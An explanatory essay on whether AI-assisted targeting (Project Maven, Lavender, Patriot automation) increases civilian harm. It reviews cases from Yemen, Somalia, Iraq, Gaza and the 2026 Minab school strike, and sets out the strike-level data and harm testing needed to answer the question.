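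A few strikes can cause much of a campaign's civilian harm, as in the 2025 American campaign in Yemen. American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes on Houthi targets in seven weeks, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) by Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties. The Pentagon assessed that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025 and two in 2024 (Al-Monitor, 2026). By its count, all 153 died in three strikes in Yemen, including 80 at a port and 68 at a detention center for migrants. Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents, nearly as many deaths as in the previous 20 years of American strikes in Yemen.

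Most of the people killed at the port worked there. A weapon that hits a port as ordered has not misidentified its target, so better target recognition would not have saved them. Two strikes caused nearly all the deaths in the official count, and they would barely affect a system's average accuracy over 1,000 strikes.

### The first years of Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon program that introduced AI for finding targets in drone footage, reached Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79.

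At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths are therefore due to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to a higher death toll per strike. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five, but with so few strikes, an increase that large could easily be chance.

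These figures do not show that Maven caused the deaths. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have raised the death toll without any AI.

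They are also not a fair test of an accurate system, because Maven's first models correctly detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 percent. Current models may do much better. Palantir, which makes today's Maven Smart System, told the investigators that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia, but information about which strikes used it remains classified, so evidence of a benefit would also be hard to find.

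A 2019 attack in Syria illustrates the difference between detecting a vehicle and identifying the people in it. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told the broadcaster NPR that the three men inside were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed two of his friends, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody established who was in it.

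### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend an area against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly planes. On March 23, one battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Although the victims were friendly aircrew, the same kind of wrong engagement can harm civilians.

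The Patriots had succeeded in their mission. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that they had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that at least eight of the engagements had clearly succeeded. Testing a Patriot battery only against target missiles would not have revealed the danger to friendly aircraft.

The board also explained why a rare error could kill. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly plane for a threat. If there were two million, two shootdowns would mean an error rate of one in a million. To rule out a higher rate, testers would have needed about 2.3 million encounters without a mistake.

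A cheaper harm test could still have revealed much of the problem, and in a sense training exercises before the war did. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many of them. The army had this evidence of the hazard but fielded the system without acting on it. The board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix the problem. It also criticized the Patriot's largely automatic operation, in which crews were trained to trust the software.

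### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army had approved its widespread use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

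The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or the sample, so they cannot check either account against the records.

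If the officers are right, the army had assured the accuracy of a list of names. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not all of them were necessarily attacked. The check could reveal those errors, so it was partly a test for harm, and somebody then decided that the error rate was acceptable.

But the check did not count the people who lived with those on the list. The officers said that the army often bombed suspects at home, and that in the early weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In an invented case, the army bombs 1,000 homes, and each bomb kills the marked person and five relatives. If 90 percent of the names are correct, 100 wrongly marked people and 5,000 relatives die. A perfect list of 1,000 names would spare the 100, but 5,000 relatives would still die. A useful harm test would have counted the people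 in the buildings, and the main remedy would have been a stricter limit on civilian deaths.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

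Satellite images show how someone could have mistaken the school for a military building, since it once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base, watchtowers came down and new public entrances opened. The school had a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Its conversion was visible in publicly available images well before the strike.

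The official account has changed and remains incomplete. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that President Trump had claimed Iran hit the school, and that three current and former defense officials disputed this. Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to comment during the investigation. Hegseth alleged at a briefing that Iranians were using schools to launch attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but experts said the school's location beside a base did not make it a lawful target.

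An initial military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible for the strike on a school in Iran, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). A person briefed on a preliminary assessment told CBS News that the United States had not targeted the school intentionally and may have relied on old intelligence that still listed the area as part of a military installation.

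According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said a general from outside Central Command then took over the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April, but Central Command held on to it. Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. In late October the Pentagon still had not announced a release date.

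### Was AI to blame for Minab?

AI played a large part in the campaign. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). That does not establish that Maven picked the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had, Air Force Times reported, and no published finding has answered the question.

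Investigators examined whether AI was at fault, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper added that Anthropic's Claude, which works with Maven, helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Former military leaders told the outlet that the complex would have been a deliberate target, which planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.

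Two leaked accounts describe failures to check old information. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, describes an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, a note that others missed, and computer systems that did not share data. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their accounts.

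AI could also have contributed without choosing the school. The Decoder cites reports that AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If planners had to approve far more targets in the same time, they had less time to check each one. This is plausible, but only the investigation's records could show how long anyone spent reviewing the Minab target.

If the error came from old intelligence, it was already in the target record, so no test of the missiles would have prevented the strike. Testing whether software could recognize a military building in a photograph might not have helped either.

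A harm test of the target list could have found the error. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites since analysts last reviewed them. A random check of 230 targets would have about a 73 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, but would probably miss most of the others. Checking all 1,000 against recent images at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts, which is a modest effort for fixed targets chosen long before a war.

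The software could also block a target from reaching a strike planner until somebody had confirmed a recent review. If CNN's sources are right, the platform only displayed a warning, which people can ignore. The software should record any override of the block, as a weapon's ethical governor should. Lewis and Ilachinski's proposal to have AI look for changes at a site closely fits this case. Minab may therefore support using more AI to check targets, even if AI also helped planners move through the list too fast.

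### The offices meant to learn from civilian deaths

In August 2022, after years of criticism over civilian casualties, the Pentagon launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. According to American Courant (2026), the plan directed the military to track, investigate and reduce civilian harm, and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and analysis. DoD Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023, made this work standing policy, which federal law requires the department to have.

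Harm specialists provide harm-avoidance assurance for military operations as a whole, because they examine what happened to people after troops used a weapon. Their findings could have supplied what the Pentagon's AI tests lack, such as realistic examples of vehicles and buildings that soldiers mistake for targets.

Soon after taking office in 2025, Hegseth asked top commanders about cutting the program. Senior officers advised keeping it, but he cut it anyway (Defense One, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026). In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal legislation behind the program (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). The center's permanent staff fell from 40 to nine by the end of fiscal 2025, according to Thairath Online. Wes Bryant, who lost his job as the center's chief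 of harm assessments, told The Intercept that the remaining staff have "little to no influence on or oversight or visibility on operations".

The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded in May 2026 that the cuts endangered missions as well as civilians, whereas Hegseth has argued that overly restrictive rules hold troops back. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the inspector general found officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the plan, possibly in violation of federal law. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report Revealing Violations* presents the report as a firmer finding that the department is breaking both its own policy and the law.

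The military also stopped funding a civilian harm database that could have helped corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. On the day the report was released, the top American commander in the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of such strikes, according to The Intercept.

After the cuts, a smaller staff can investigate fewer reports, so the official count of civilian deaths may fall even if the deaths do not. Larger staffs had also missed deaths, including many that outside groups documented first, and the cuts do not prove that the center would have prevented any particular strike. In his June letter on Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego also asked what capacity the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had to limit civilian harm. Defense One reported in August that the backlash might lead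 the Pentagon to restore part of the program.

### What data would settle the question

Researchers would need a record of every strike, including what the commander meant to hit, what the weapon hit, who died, and whether AI had found or ranked the target. They could then compare strikes with and without AI in the same war and under the same rules. To have a four-in-five chance of telling an error rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent, they would need about 435 strikes of each kind. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, puts the number of US strikes in Iran at 13,500 and writes that the AI system Maven supported almost all of them. That leaves few strikes without AI, so researchers would have to look for them in earlier campaigns and allow for differences between the campaigns.

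That comparison would measure only the harm per strike. To estimate the effect on total harm, researchers would also need to know how many strikes happened only because of AI. If the military introduced the software in different commands at different times, researchers could compare how quickly the number of strikes increased in each. They could also ask analysts to record whether they would have found each target without the software.

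No single organization has published all of this. The military commands hold strike records and know which strikes used AI, and the department or its contractors should have the software's logs. Israel holds the equivalent records for Lavender. Hospitals, local journalists and monitors such as Airwars often know more about who died, but they don't know what the intended target was. Some of this information is becoming harder to get. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and the end of November 2026, but stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

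Congress already requires a yearly report on civilian casualties and could require it to state whether each strike used AI. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 lists its estimated cost as about $2,450. Adding a column for AI use would raise that cost only slightly, but the investigations needed to fill it in would cost far more. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that 18 incidents were still under investigation when the report came out, and that the next report, covering the war in Iran, will probably show higher casualties.
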